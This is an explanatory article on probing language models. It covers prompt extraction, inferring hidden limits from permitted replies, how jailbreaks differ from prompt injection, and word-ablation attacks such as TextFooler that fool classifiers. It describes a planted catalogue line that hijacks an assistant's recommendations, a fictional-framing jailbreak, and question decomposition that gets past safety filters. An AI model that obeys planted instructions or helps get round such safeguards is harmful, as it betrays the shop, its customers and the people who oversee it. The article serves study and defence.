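# Probing language models with crafted words: hidden instructions, private data and wrong answers

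## What does it mean to probe a deployed language model?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given some text, it computes how likely each possible next token is (a token is a word or a piece of a word), selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. Chatbots, shop assistants and coding tools run on such models. The companies behind them keep much hidden, including the instructions that steer the model, the documents and customer records it draws on, and its training text. Probing means sending chosen inputs to such a system to learn about it from the replies. For example, a researcher adds, removes or replaces a word in a question and compares the answers. This doesn't require breaking into the system or having a copy of the model. Researchers have recovered hidden instructions and private data this way, and have found short, irrelevant additions that make a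 model answer wrongly.

### The parts of an application

A chatbot on a company's website is a language model with a fair amount of ordinary software around it. For example, a fictional bookshop with an assistant on its site pays a company such as OpenAI or Google to use its model rather than training one. The shop then writes a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that a developer places in the context before the user's message, usually hidden from the user. The context is all the text the model has when it writes a reply. The shop instructs the assistant to recommend books from stock, lets it offer an unhappy customer a discount of up to 15%, and has it forward requests for out-of-print titles to a supplier who works from home. The instructions also include the supplier's private address. The owner wants to keep both the discount limit and the address hidden from customers.

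When a customer writes, the application searches the shop's catalogue and its returns policy and copies the matching passages into the context, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. It then adds stored memories, which are notes from earlier conversations, such as that this customer buys detective novels and once complained about a late parcel, followed by the new message. An input filter may check the message before it goes to the model, and an output filter may check the reply before it goes to the customer. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks and defences from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes filters that are language models set up to classify text as harmful or undesirable. Other filters check whether the reply overlaps with the system prompt.

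Developers do put private information, such as home addresses, in the prompts of real applications. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, studied 1,200 public applications on six commercial platforms. Of the applications whose system prompts leaked, 2.9% exposed personal details of the developer, such as phone numbers and home addresses, and 1.6% exposed access secrets. The developer of one popular travel planner had pasted the key to a mapping service into the prompt. Developers do this because the system prompt tends to hold whatever an application needs in order to act. Yang and colleagues compare it to the core logic of an older kind of program.

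The customer's own words make up a small share of the context, and much of the rest comes from the system prompt, memory and files. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) makes this point about its Claude models. The context can be very large, up to 1,050,000 tokens for the model described in OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra*. System prompts may be getting shorter. Anthropic cut more than 80% of the one in Claude Code, its programming tool, for its newest models and measured no loss on its coding tests. Claude Code also now saves memories about the user and the work automatically. If other companies follow, more of what an application hides will be in memories and files, and less in its instructions.

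### One sequence of tokens

These texts come from different people, whom the bookshop's owner trusts to very different degrees, yet the model receives them as a single sequence. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, shows how this happens. The developer supplies a list of messages, each with a role: "system" for directives, "user" for the customer, and "assistant" for the model's own earlier replies. A template then turns the list into one string of tokens, often with special tokens marking where one speaker stops and the next begins. Two chat models in the guide use different markers, though both are built on the same base model. The markers are a convention each model learned in training, and they do not make it process the messages separately.

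In symbols, if the context is the sequence $x_{1:t} = (x_1, \ldots, x_t)$, a model with parameters $\theta$ computes a probability for every possible next token, $p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{1:t})$; this is the definition in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026). For the bookshop, write $s$ for the system prompt, $d$ for the retrieved documents, $m$ for the memories and $u$ for the customer's message. The probability of a whole reply $y$ is then a product with one factor for each token:

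$$p(y \mid s, d, m, u) = \prod_i p_\theta(y_i \mid s, d, m, u, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

Every factor is conditioned on the hidden text $s$. The customer chooses only $u$ and receives only $y$, but $y$ depends on both $u$ and $s$. All probing of hidden text relies on this dependence. For example, if the owner had set the limit at 20%, the probabilities of the various replies to a question about discounts would be different, so the replies are evidence about the limit.

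A reply depends on all the text in the model's context, but not equally on every part. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* explains that the transformer, the design these models use, lets every token draw on every other, which makes $n^2$ pairs for $n$ tokens. It also reports that models recall information from the context less accurately as the context grows. A hidden word may change a reply too little to detect, and because the application usually selects tokens partly at random, the same question can get different answers. People have to measure case by case how much of the hidden text shows up in the replies.

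The single sequence also explains why a model told to keep a secret may still reveal it. A database can keep commands separate from data, so that nothing a customer types into a form can run as a command. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, 2025) that a language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. Training can make a model favour the system prompt over the customer's message, but this is only a tendency, which a customer can try to overcome.

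### What an outsider can observe

Black-box access is the ability to send inputs to a model and read its replies, without seeing its weights (the numbers set by training) or internal workings. Authors disagree about whether it includes access to token probabilities, the chances a model assigns to each possible next token. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count this as "grey-box" access, one step up. Vassilev and colleagues treat the probabilities as one of the ways replies to queries can vary in detail. The second usage suits probing better, since a user who gets the probabilities still only sends inputs and reads what comes back.

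The bookshop's customer sees only text, not token probabilities, but can partly make up for this by repeating a query. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) estimates a token's probability by asking $m$ times, counting how often that token comes next and dividing by $m$. *Ventor-QTest* (2026), an audit of companies that host language models, applies the same principle. It collects 50 one-token replies to each of 12 contexts from each of seven services, or 4,200 calls in all. Estimates from 50 replies are imprecise. An estimate near one half has a standard error of about seven percentage points, and a token with a true probability of 1 in 1,000 will be missing from about 95% of such batches.

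A service that shows token probabilities supplies these figures in one reply, provided the token is on its list. The lists have been shrinking. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, tabulates what the main providers return, covering models up to March 2026. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave up to twenty tokens at each step, GPT-5 gave none, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 give at most five, and only in some configurations. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave twenty, but Gemini 3.0 Pro gives none. Claude has never shown any. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) still describes twenty as typical, and it suggests that a short list hides little when the question is yes-or-no. On three open models, the paper recomputed a score based on the probabilities of "yes" and "no", using only the top twenty tokens. This changed the measure of how well the score sorted the cases, which runs from 0 to 1,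 by less than 0.0001.

Many current models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) points out that this text can hold user data and secrets from the context. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google no longer return it in plain form. OpenAI provides a summary on request, according to *Reasoning models* in its developer documentation. Anthropic also returns only a summary, and for many models it omits even that by default.

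The remaining signal is length. Anyone can count the words of a reply, and OpenAI also reports the exact number of reasoning tokens used to produce it. In one documented example, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens were reasoning tokens. Length gives little information about a text, but the token count does show how much reasoning the model produced that the user isn't allowed to read.

What an outsider can see depends on how they reach the model. Token probabilities and reasoning counts go to whoever calls the model through its programming interface. In the example, that is the bookshop, which already knows its own system prompt. A customer who wants the discount limit normally has only text to work from. Someone curious about what the model memorised in training can open an account with the provider and use every field the interface returns.

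### What people probe for

One aim of probing is prompt extraction, which means recovering a hidden system prompt from a model's replies, either word for word or in substance. A customer who has worked out that the assistant will go no higher than 15% has learned what the owner meant to hide, even if the assistant never quotes the instruction.

Another aim of probing is to obtain private data, which can be in the model's context or its weights. The context holds the supplier's address, the memories and the retrieved documents. The weights hold other data because models memorise some of the text they train on, and recovering that text from the replies is called training-data extraction. The owner can delete the address from the prompt, but cannot delete a sentence that the model memorised during training at another company.

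People also probe for wrong answers. A trigger is a short piece of text that changes a model's answer when added to an input, even though it should not. If a customer adds a remark about the weather and the assistant then wrongly answers that a book on the shelf is out of print, the remark is a trigger. The customer has found a weakness, but nothing has leaked. An attacker may pursue any of these aims with or without a jailbreak (an input that gets a model to produce content it was trained to refuse) or a prompt injection (text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its developer's or user's).

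### Other meanings of "ablation" and "probing"

"Ablation and probing attack" is a loose description of this activity, not a standard term. Vassilev and colleagues index attacks under names such as prompt extraction, data extraction and membership inference (working out whether a given text was in the training data), but neither their index nor their glossary has an entry for ablation or probing. Here, "ablation" means input ablation, which is removing one or more parts of an input at a time to see how the output changes. Machine-learning researchers also use both words in other senses.

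An ablation study removes parts of a method to find out which ones matter. The method in Hsiao for having a model grade texts starts with a plain prompt and adds a warning against overconfidence and a request to argue both sides. Removing the warning raised the calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, on all ten models. On GPT-4o, it rose from 4.1% to 10.9%. This also removes words from a prompt, but the researcher wrote the prompt and already knows its contents.

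Ablation can also mean switching off part of the model itself. Researchers set the output of a neuron or a group of neurons to zero, then run the model to see what it can no longer do. In the same line of research, a "probe" is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. They use it to test whether the activations can predict some property of the text, such as its language or whether it is true. Both methods require access to the inside of the model, which the bookshop's customer does not have.

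### Auditors and developers

Many people probe models with the owner's permission, often because they have few other ways to study them. Outside evaluators who test models for dangerous abilities often get only black-box access, according to Charnock and colleagues. Sometimes that access is also brief. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. *AgentTrace* (2026) describes an auditor who sends inputs to an agent, a program that lets a model use tools, and infers from the tool calls and error messages which of several known models runs it. In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026), the auditors ask a model whether a proposed action has support, first with the full context and then without the parts that should not count, and measure how much the answer changes.

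A failed search proves little in these audits, as in attacks. Charnock and colleagues worry that tests from outside will miss dangerous abilities, and they expect deeper access to reduce the number missed.

Developers probe their own systems before others do. The bookshop's owner would be wise to spend an afternoon trying to get the address out of the assistant. Companies that train models can also plant easily recognised artificial records, called "canaries", in the training data. Vassilev and colleagues describe privacy audits that measure how often the canaries appear in the output. The auditor knows exactly which text to look for, which an outside attacker seldom does.

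## How does probing differ from jailbreaking and prompt injection?

Probing, jailbreaking and prompt injection all involve sending a language model carefully chosen text, but for different purposes. A jailbreaker wants forbidden content, an injector wants control of the model, and a prober wants information. The prober may get it even if none of the model's replies break a rule.

### Three people at the bookshop

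Suppose a customer of the fictional bookshop wants a recipe for a poison. The company that made the model trained it to refuse such requests, so the customer presents this one as research for a detective novel. If the assistant writes out the recipe, the jailbreak has worked. The jailbreak doesn't depend on the shop's own instructions, and the customer could have tried it on the model without them.

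In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker never talks to the assistant. For example, a small publisher that wants to sell more books adds a line to the description of one of its titles, telling any language model that reads it to recommend that title whatever the customer asked for. The application copies the description into the context with the rest of the catalogue, and the assistant may obey the instruction. Recommending books is the assistant's job, so the attack doesn't ask for content it would normally refuse. The customer is one of the victims. In a direct prompt injection, the customer is the attacker and types the competing instructions into the chat.

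A third person wants to know the discount limit. In separate chats, this customer describes various complaints and asks whether a particular discount is available. The assistant agrees to 10% in one chat and 15% in another, and declines 20% in a third. Each reply follows the owner's instructions, but together they reveal the limit.

| | Jailbreak | Prompt injection | Probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Content the model's maker trained it to refuse | Having the model carry out the attacker's instructions | Learning something about the system |
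| Whose rules the attacker breaks | The model maker's | The developer's or the user's | Sometimes the developer's, sometimes nobody's in any single exchange |
| Who writes the hostile text | Usually the user | The user, or a third party whose text the model reads | The user, though the text may look harmless |
| What counts as success | A reply with the forbidden content | The model does the attacker's task | The prober knows more than before |

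These are typical cases, and real ones overlap. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of how attackers construct injections, defines a jailbreak by its goal and target but an injection by how it works, so an attack can be both or only one. For example, getting a support bot to recommend a competitor is only an injection. The poison request, sent to a model with no system prompt, is only a jailbreak, because there are no instructions to override. Simon Willison, the developer who coined the term "prompt injection", similarly says that an attack is a prompt injection only if the application joins trusted text to untrusted text, as quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*.

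Probing can also be prompt injection. Damianakis and Psounis count extracting a confidential system prompt as injection because the attacker overrides the developer's instruction to keep it secret. The customer who asked about discounts didn't override any instruction, so whether prompt extraction is injection depends on the prober's method.

### Information extraction in the NIST taxonomy

Vassilev and colleagues wrote a catalogue of attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that is a common reference. It sorts attacks on generative AI first by what the attacker wants. Its index lists "Prompt Extraction", "Data Extraction" and "Membership Inference" under "Privacy Compromises". In the body of the catalogue, "Information Extraction" is a subsection of "Direct Prompting Attacks and Mitigations", which covers attacks by the system's main user. That subsection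 covers the extraction of memorised training data, system prompts and other text in the context, and facts about the model itself, such as its architecture.

The customer who worked out the discount limit would come under direct prompting. So would the one who wanted the poison recipe, since the glossary defines a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack intended to get around restrictions on a model's output. The publisher belongs under "Indirect Prompt Injection" because it attacks through a text that the model reads rather than through the chat.

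The index lists "Prompt Injection" under four headings, "Availability Violations", "Integrity Violations", "Privacy Compromises" and "Misuse Violations", because an attacker can use it to disrupt a service, corrupt its answers, obtain private data or produce prohibited content. Triggers, the short additions that make a model answer wrongly, fit the index less well. The nearest entry is "Evasion", which means altering an input so that a model misjudges it, but the index lists it only for predictive AI, such as image classifiers.

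Vassilev and colleagues also note that many jailbreaking techniques work for extracting data. A customer who wants the supplier's address may try the same fictional framing as the one who wanted the poison. Extraction can also help a jailbreaker. SecureFlag, a security training company, warns that leaked context can contain policy logic, tool definitions or other details that make an attacker more capable. Someone who has read the shop's instructions knows the assistant's rules and can aim a later attack at them.

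### One forbidden reply or many permitted ones

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, give the difference between the poison recipe and the discount limit a formal definition. They call people who want one forbidden output "security adversaries". For each input $q$ there is a set $T_q$ of impermissible replies, and the adversary's score for a reply $a$ is

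$$s(q, a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a \in T_q \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Jailbreakers and prompt injectors both fit this definition. "Inferential adversaries" want the answer to some question, and don't care whether any single reply is forbidden. Let $p_0$ be the probability they gave to the right answer before the exchange and $p_1$ the probability they give it afterwards. The leakage is then

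$$L = p_1 \log \frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

The logarithm measures how far the belief has moved, and the factor $p_1$ reduces the score if the adversary is still very unsure at the end. For example, moves from 0.1 to 0.9 and from 0.001 to 0.009 are both ninefold increases, so the logarithm is the same, but with natural logarithms $L$ is 1.98 for the first and 0.02 for the second.

In the bookshop example, suppose the customer at first thinks that limits of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% are equally likely, and that the assistant always keeps to its limit. The offer of 10% rules out 5%, the offer of 15% rules out 10%, and the refusal of 20% leaves only 15%. The probability of the right answer, 15%, rises from 1/4 to 1/3, then 1/2, then 1, and $L$ rises from 0 to 0.10, 0.35 and 1.39. A judge (here, a program or model that checks replies) that compares each reply with the forbidden ones scores all three 0.

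Making the judge stricter doesn't help much. If it blocked every mention of 15%, it would also block offers the owner wants the assistant to make. No single reply contains the secret, so a judge that examines one reply at a time won't find it. To catch the customer, the shop would have to track what several replies reveal together, and the customer can make that harder by opening a new chat for each question.

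Some jailbreaks also take many harmless-looking turns, but they aren't inferential attacks, because they end in a forbidden reply that an output filter can still block. Some probing isn't inferential either. A customer who gets the assistant to recite its system prompt has obtained one forbidden output, and a filter that compares replies with the prompt may catch it.

Glukhov and colleagues tested whether the combining of permitted replies works in practice. They gave a small language model, the attacker, multiple-choice questions on hazardous topics, chosen so that safety filters would block them if anyone asked them outright. The attacker could consult a larger model, the victim, up to six times per question, with filters in between. In one condition it used question decomposition, which means breaking the question into smaller ones that look harmless and combining the answers. In the other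 it used PAIR, a standard jailbreak method in which one model keeps rewriting a prompt until another complies. The researchers then compared the attacker's probability for the right answer before and after. The preprint, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), gives these averages, with standard errors for the leakage:

| Questions and attacking model | Leakage, decomposition | Leakage, PAIR | p-value of the difference | Filter flags per attack, decomposition | Filter flags per attack, PAIR |
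|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral-7B | 0.95 ± 0.22 | 0.43 ± 0.12 | 0.034 | 0.34 | 1.15 |
| Biology, Llama-8B | 0.59 ± 0.09 | 0.28 ± 0.06 | 0.0055 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Chemistry, Mistral-7B | 0.48 ± 0.10 | 0.32 ± 0.12 | 0.317 | 0.30 | 2.07 |
| Chemistry, Llama-8B | 0.38 ± 0.05 | 0.16 ± 0.04 | 0.0004 | 0.11 | 0.58 |

Decomposition leaked about 1.5 to 2.5 times as much as PAIR, and the filters flagged PAIR three to seven times as often as decomposition. One of the four differences in leakage, for chemistry with the Mistral attacker, could easily be due to chance.

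The conference version used 744 questions (126 in biology, 283 in chemistry and 335 in computer security), more filters and four victim models. Decomposition again did best. It also remained effective against a victim that had undergone unlearning, a kind of retraining meant to remove hazardous knowledge, which had cut that model's own score on the full set of test questions from 66% to 37.5%.

The comparison somewhat favored decomposition, which could gain a little from every reply, while PAIR had to get past the filters and also get a clear answer to a question they were likely to block. Glukhov and colleagues suggest this as a reason for PAIR's weaker results. Decomposition also failed in many cases, sometimes because the attacker left out context that the victim needed, and sometimes because the answer was a bare fact with no parts to ask about separately. The experiment covered only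 one jailbreak method, on open models from 2024, so the ratios may well be different for newer models or stronger jailbreaks. It still shows that an attacker can learn a good deal while rarely triggering the filters.

### Are the categories too blurred to be useful?

People arguably use these terms less neatly than these distinctions suggest. According to Pillar Security's *The Terminology Problem Causing Security Teams Real Risks*, jailbreaking is classed as a form of prompt injection by both OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks, and MITRE, which maintains a catalogue of attacks on AI. This makes some sense, since both kinds of attacker manipulate a model through crafted input. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) instead treats them as successive steps. Injection gets the attacker's text into the context, and jailbreaking then bypasses the model's limits, including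 any that the application's system prompt imposes. By that definition, a customer who persuades the assistant to ignore a shop rule has jailbroken it.

Papers also disagree about how to classify prompt extraction. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) counts it as one of two standard forms of direct injection. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), an audit of the names of attacks in research papers, reserves "prompt injection" for instructions that arrive through external data, which rules out direct injection by definition. It has separate subcategories for "system prompt extraction" and "probing & reconnaissance". Damianakis and Psounis surveyed more than twenty public datasets of injection attacks and found that none used a standardised set of categories. One specialist, Schulhoff (2024), describes in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking* having long thought of jailbreaking as a subset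 of injection and dropping that view after an online conversation.

The objection is right about the labels, but the bookshop's owner still has three different problems, and a test for one can miss the others. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) starts from a hazardous request and records whether the reply violates a safety standard. It then transforms the request with an attack and measures how much worse the model does. An assistant could pass this test and still push the publisher's book on every customer. A test for injection has to check whether the model carried out the planted instruction. To test the discount limit, the tester needs to know what the customer believed about it before and after talking to the assistant.

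Some companies and standards bodies already treat inference as a separate problem. Microsoft (2023) published a severity classification for weaknesses in AI systems that includes the category "Inferential Information Disclosure". A weakness counts only if an attacker can make inferences with sufficient confidence or accuracy, and Microsoft grades its severity by how sensitive the data is. OWASP groups jailbreaking with prompt injection but lists leaks separately. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that the 2026 list has separate entries for prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and hidden context exposure. SecureFlag says the last of these covers hidden text that an attacker has "extracted, inferred, or reconstructed", which would include the discount limit.

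The defences differ as well. Safety training by the model's maker may stop the model from giving out the poison recipe, but it doesn't train the model to refuse to recommend a book. The shop can defend against the publisher by filtering the catalogue text or restricting what the assistant does after reading it. Neither measure would have stopped the customer who asked about discounts. To do that, the owner would have to limit how much the replies reveal in total, and Glukhov and colleagues prove that such a limit also restricts what honest users can learn. Pillar Security points out that buyers of security products can easily miss these differences, because vendors promise "prompt injection protection" without specifying which attacks they mean.

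## How does removing words show what an answer depends on?

The simplest way to learn which words of an input matter is to take one out, run the model again and compare the answers. Researchers call this leave-one-out, the most basic form of input ablation. Only one word changes between the two runs, so any difference in the answer comes from that change, whereas the bookshop customer who asked about discounts wrote a new message each time.

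Write $x = (w_1, \ldots, w_n)$ for the input, $y$ for the model's original answer and $x_{\setminus i}$ for the input without word $i$. The leave-one-out score of that word is

$$s_i = P(y \mid x) - P(y \mid x_{\setminus i})$$

A positive score means the word supported the answer, and a negative score means the word counted against it. A score near zero means the model would have given much the same answer without the word.

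For example, a sentiment classifier, a program that sorts texts into positive and negative, might receive this invented film review of twenty words: "The plot is thin and the dialogue drags in places, but the acting throughout this long film is simply superb."

| Input | P(positive) | Score of the missing word |
|---|---|---|
| Full review | 0.82 | |
| Without "superb" | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| Without "thin" | 0.90 | −0.08 |

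The answer "positive" depends heavily on "superb", and without it the classifier would call the review negative. The word "thin" counts slightly against the answer. Scoring every word takes 21 runs, one for the full review and one with each word removed.

A chatbot's answer is usually longer than one word, and any particular long reply has a tiny probability. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) keeps the original reply fixed and computes how likely the model is to produce exactly that text from the shortened input. It then compares the probabilities before and after the removal as a ratio, by subtracting their logarithms. For "superb" this gives $\ln 0.82 - \ln 0.31 = 0.97$.

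### When single removals mislead

Suppose the reviewer had called the acting "superb and brilliant". Either word is enough to carry the praise, so removing one changes little. With invented numbers again:

| Input | P(positive) |
|---|---|
| Both words | 0.85 |
| Without "superb" | 0.83 |
| Without "brilliant" | 0.82 |
| Without either | 0.31 |

Removing both words lowers the probability by 0.54, but their leave-one-out scores of 0.02 and 0.03 suggest that neither word matters. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an extreme case. Three AI agents produce the same perfect answer, which is worth 14 points no matter how many of them contribute it. Removing any one agent leaves the total at 14, so all three score zero.

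In real documents, removing one passage often fails to reveal that an answer depends on a fact, because the same fact appears elsewhere. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) tested models on questions about page images in which a fact can appear more than once. The researchers first covered only the place the dataset listed as the answer's source, then every place where the fact appeared. For 41–56% of the items in this test, covering the listed place made it look unnecessary, but covering every copy changed the answer. A low score, which means that removing a passage had little effect, therefore doesn't show that the model ignored the passage.

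Words can also change each other's effect. On its own, "dull" counts against a film, but in "hardly dull" it is part of the praise. To catch such cases, a researcher has to remove words in combination, and the number of combinations grows very fast with the length of the text. Twenty words allow 20 single removals, 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and a total of $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, subsets.

One remedy is the Shapley value, which averages a word's contribution over all the orders in which the words could be added. It gives "superb" and "brilliant" about 0.27 each, which adds up to the full 0.54. An exact calculation needs every subset of the words, so it is impractical for all but short texts.

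Other methods run the model on a sample of subsets and estimate the rest. *SPEX* (2025) assumes that only a few combinations matter, which lets it handle about a thousand parts. In one test, on questions that needed facts from up to three sentences, it recovered the combinations marked by human annotators more often than the other methods tested. *ProxySPEX* (2025) also uses the observation that when a large combination matters, smaller groups within it usually do too. It reproduced the models' outputs 20% more faithfully than methods that score each part separately, with a tenth of the runs that SPEX needs. This is decent evidence that interactions between parts are involved in how language models use text, and that scoring each part separately misses some of them.

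Removing a word also tends to leave text nobody would write. Without "superb", the invented review ends with "is simply". The classifier learned from finished sentences, so part of the drop to 0.31 may come from the broken ending rather than the missing praise. In their experiments for *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) leave the words in place and reduce the attention the model pays to them. They note that researchers have not agreed on how to do this. Reducing attention also requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders can only delete or replace words. A sensible check is to replace the word with a neutral one of the same kind, such as "adequate" for "superb", and see whether the score still drops.

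### Rankings as a guide for attacks

Attackers used such scores before chatbots became common. Websites relied on classifiers to detect spam and abusive comments and to sort reviews. To fool one, an attacker had to change a text so that the program misclassified it but people still understood it. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2023) describe in *BufferSearch* the two stages that most of these attacks share. The attacker ranks the words by their influence on the answer, then alters the most influential ones until the answer changes. Both stages take many queries, which a monitoring system may notice.

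*Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) describes an early example, an attack called DeepWordBug. It scored how much each word affected the model's output, then misspelled the top-ranked words. One scoring method replaced each word with a marker for "unknown" instead of deleting it. Others compared the model's output on the text up to a word, or from that word onwards, with and without the word. Across eight datasets of news, reviews, spam and other texts, the best scoring method cut the accuracy of a word-based network by 68% on average, and that of a character-based one by 48%. Misspelling randomly chosen words cut accuracy by only 7% and 11% respectively. However, the attack could change up to 30 characters, which is a lot for news items that averaged 41 words.

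Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TEXTBUGGER*, used the leave-one-out score defined above. To save queries, their attack first found the sentences that mattered most and scored only the words in those. It then tried several misspellings and a similar word, and kept whichever lowered the classifier's confidence most. The researchers tested the attack on abusive comments and on film reviews, for which they targeted ten online services and models. On one set of long reviews, it fooled the Amazon and Microsoft services then available every time, after changing 1.2% and 5.7% of the words respectively. Google's service misjudged 70% of the altered reviews. The companies replied that they would fix the problem.

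TextFooler replaced words with synonyms instead of misspelling them. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) tested it on five classification tasks and two tasks that ask whether one sentence follows from another. One of the targets was BERT, a Google language model that was then among the best. If removing a word changes the answer, TextFooler also adds the new answer's gain in probability to the word's score. Removing "superb" from the invented review raises P(negative) from 0.18 to 0.69, so the word's score is 0.51 + 0.51 = 1.02. The attack therefore tends to start with words whose removal alone changes the answer.

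Jin and colleagues also measured how much the ranking contributed. They reran the attack on randomly chosen words, keeping the replacement method and the share of changed words the same. The table gives accuracy in per cent and includes two comparable results for DeepWordBug's "unknown" score.

| Attack and target | Texts | Before the attack | Random words changed | Top-ranked words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
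| TextFooler, BERT | Film reviews | 86.0 | 68.3 | 11.5 |
| TextFooler, BERT | News topics | 94.2 | 80.8 | 12.5 |
| TextFooler, BERT | Sentence pairs | 89.4 | 59.2 | 4.0 |
| DeepWordBug, word-based network | News topics | 90.5 | 89.3 | 36.1 |
| DeepWordBug, word-based network | Spam e-mail | 96.4 | 67.8 | 39.1 |

In every row, most of the damage depends on choosing the right words. Removing one word at a time is crude, but it was good enough for choosing them, despite the redundancy and the broken sentences. An attacker doesn't need an accurate score for every word, as long as some of the influential ones rank near the top.

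The low accuracies in the last column deserve less trust, at least for TextFooler. An altered review counts as a success only if it keeps its meaning, and the judges recruited by Jin and colleagues rated the altered texts as close to the originals. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) found that judges were on average "Not sure" whether TextFooler had preserved the meaning. When the researchers tightened the automatic checks until judges agreed that the meaning was preserved, the success rate fell by at least 71 percentage points on each of three datasets. This weakens the claim that BERT was easy to fool with true synonyms. It is weaker evidence against the ranking, because both arms of the random-word comparison used the same loose checks.

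Large language models have some of the same weakness. *PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied the three attacks to the instructions that tell a model its task, rather than to the texts it judges. TextFooler lowered performance by 31% on average, TextBugger by 21% and DeepWordBug by 17%. Across all the attacks in the study, performance fell by 69% for Vicuna, a small open model, and by 8% for GPT-4. The GPT-4 figure may be too low, because attacking it directly was too expensive, so the researchers tested it only with instructions crafted against ChatGPT. All these models are now several generations old.

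These attacks mostly tailor their changes to each text or instruction. Finding a trigger that works on many different inputs is a separate problem.

### The same score as an explanation

The bookshop's owner can also use leave-one-out. If the assistant keeps recommending one small publisher's book, the owner can remove the retrieved catalogue entries one at a time and repeat the question. If the recommendation disappears when the publisher's description is removed, the owner has found the planted instruction. Liaw and colleagues list detecting some such attacks as one use of the method, along with crediting sources and finding text that a developer can cut from the context. However, if the publisher had planted the same line in two descriptions, removing only one might change nothing.

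Explanation methods usually score whole sentences or paragraphs rather than words, partly to save computation. Liu and colleagues reduced the computation further in three main ways. They reused calculations for the part of the input before the removed passage, which saves about half the work. They scored whole paragraphs first and examined sentences only in the highest-scoring ones. They also used a smaller model from the same family to compute the scores for a large one. Together, these shortcuts made the method more than 300 times faster in some cases, while keeping it closer to the true scores than earlier alternatives.

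The paragraph shortcut works because a paragraph's score was very close to the sum of its sentences' scores, with a correlation of 0.97 on a set of questions that draw on several documents. This is compatible with the warnings about interactions, because most of a long context has little effect on the answer, so the sums agree easily. Interactions make the sums less accurate in the few passages that repeat or complete each other.

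Liaw and colleagues went further and proved that the number of runs need not grow with the length of the text. To estimate all the scores to within an error $\varepsilon$, their algorithm needs on the order of

$$\frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}$$

runs, whether the input has a thousand tokens or a million. They also proved that no algorithm of the same general kind can do substantially better. The guarantee holds only if the model is "stable", which roughly means that complicated interactions between many tokens have little effect on the output. Their experiments on a small open model were consistent with this, but they don't establish it for the largest ones.

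Liaw and colleagues' algorithm has to calculate how the output responds to tiny changes inside the model, and two of Liu and colleagues' three shortcuts also require running a model oneself. Someone with black-box access who wants a score for every word still has to send one query per word.

### When a service returns only text

All of these scores require a probability, and many services no longer provide one. A user who sees only the answer "positive" would notice that removing "superb" changes it, but not that removing "thin" raises the probability from 0.82 to 0.90. Removing most words would appear to have no effect.

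The user can still estimate the probabilities by repeating each query. With 50 replies for each version of the review, the standard error of the score for "superb" is about 0.09, which is small compared with the score of 0.51. For "thin" it is about 0.07, nearly as large as the score, so chance could easily explain the difference. Testing all twenty words this way takes 1,050 queries.

Asking the model how confident it is takes less computation. In *Confidence Elicitation*, Formento, Foo and Ng (2025) tested whether the reply could replace the missing probability. They used two open models from 2024, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and three datasets: sentences from film reviews, news items to sort by topic, and yes-or-no questions that take some reasoning. Each model made several guesses at the answer and rated its confidence in each on a five-step scale from "Lowest" to "Highest". The researchers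 combined the guesses and ratings into one number for each possible answer. Their attack replaced words with synonyms and kept any change that lowered this number for the original answer.

How well this works depends on how informative the stated confidence is. On film reviews and news, it sorted the cases well, scoring between 0.88 and 0.97 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). On the reasoning questions, it scored only 0.66 for Llama and 0.64 for Mistral. The average gap between confidence and actual accuracy ranged from 5 to 15 percentage points.

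In the main experiment, the attack chose the words to change at random. In a further test, the researchers first removed each word in turn and ranked the words by how much the stated confidence changed. This is leave-one-out with stated confidence in place of the probability. The table shows the percentage of originally correct answers that each attack turned wrong. The comparison column shows the better of two earlier attacks that see only the model's answer.

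| Model and task | Accuracy before | Earlier attacks | Stated confidence, random words | Stated confidence, ranked words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, film reviews | 90.6 | 9.7 | 19.7 | 28.3 |
| Llama, news | 61.6 | 26.7 | 30.7 | 34.1 |
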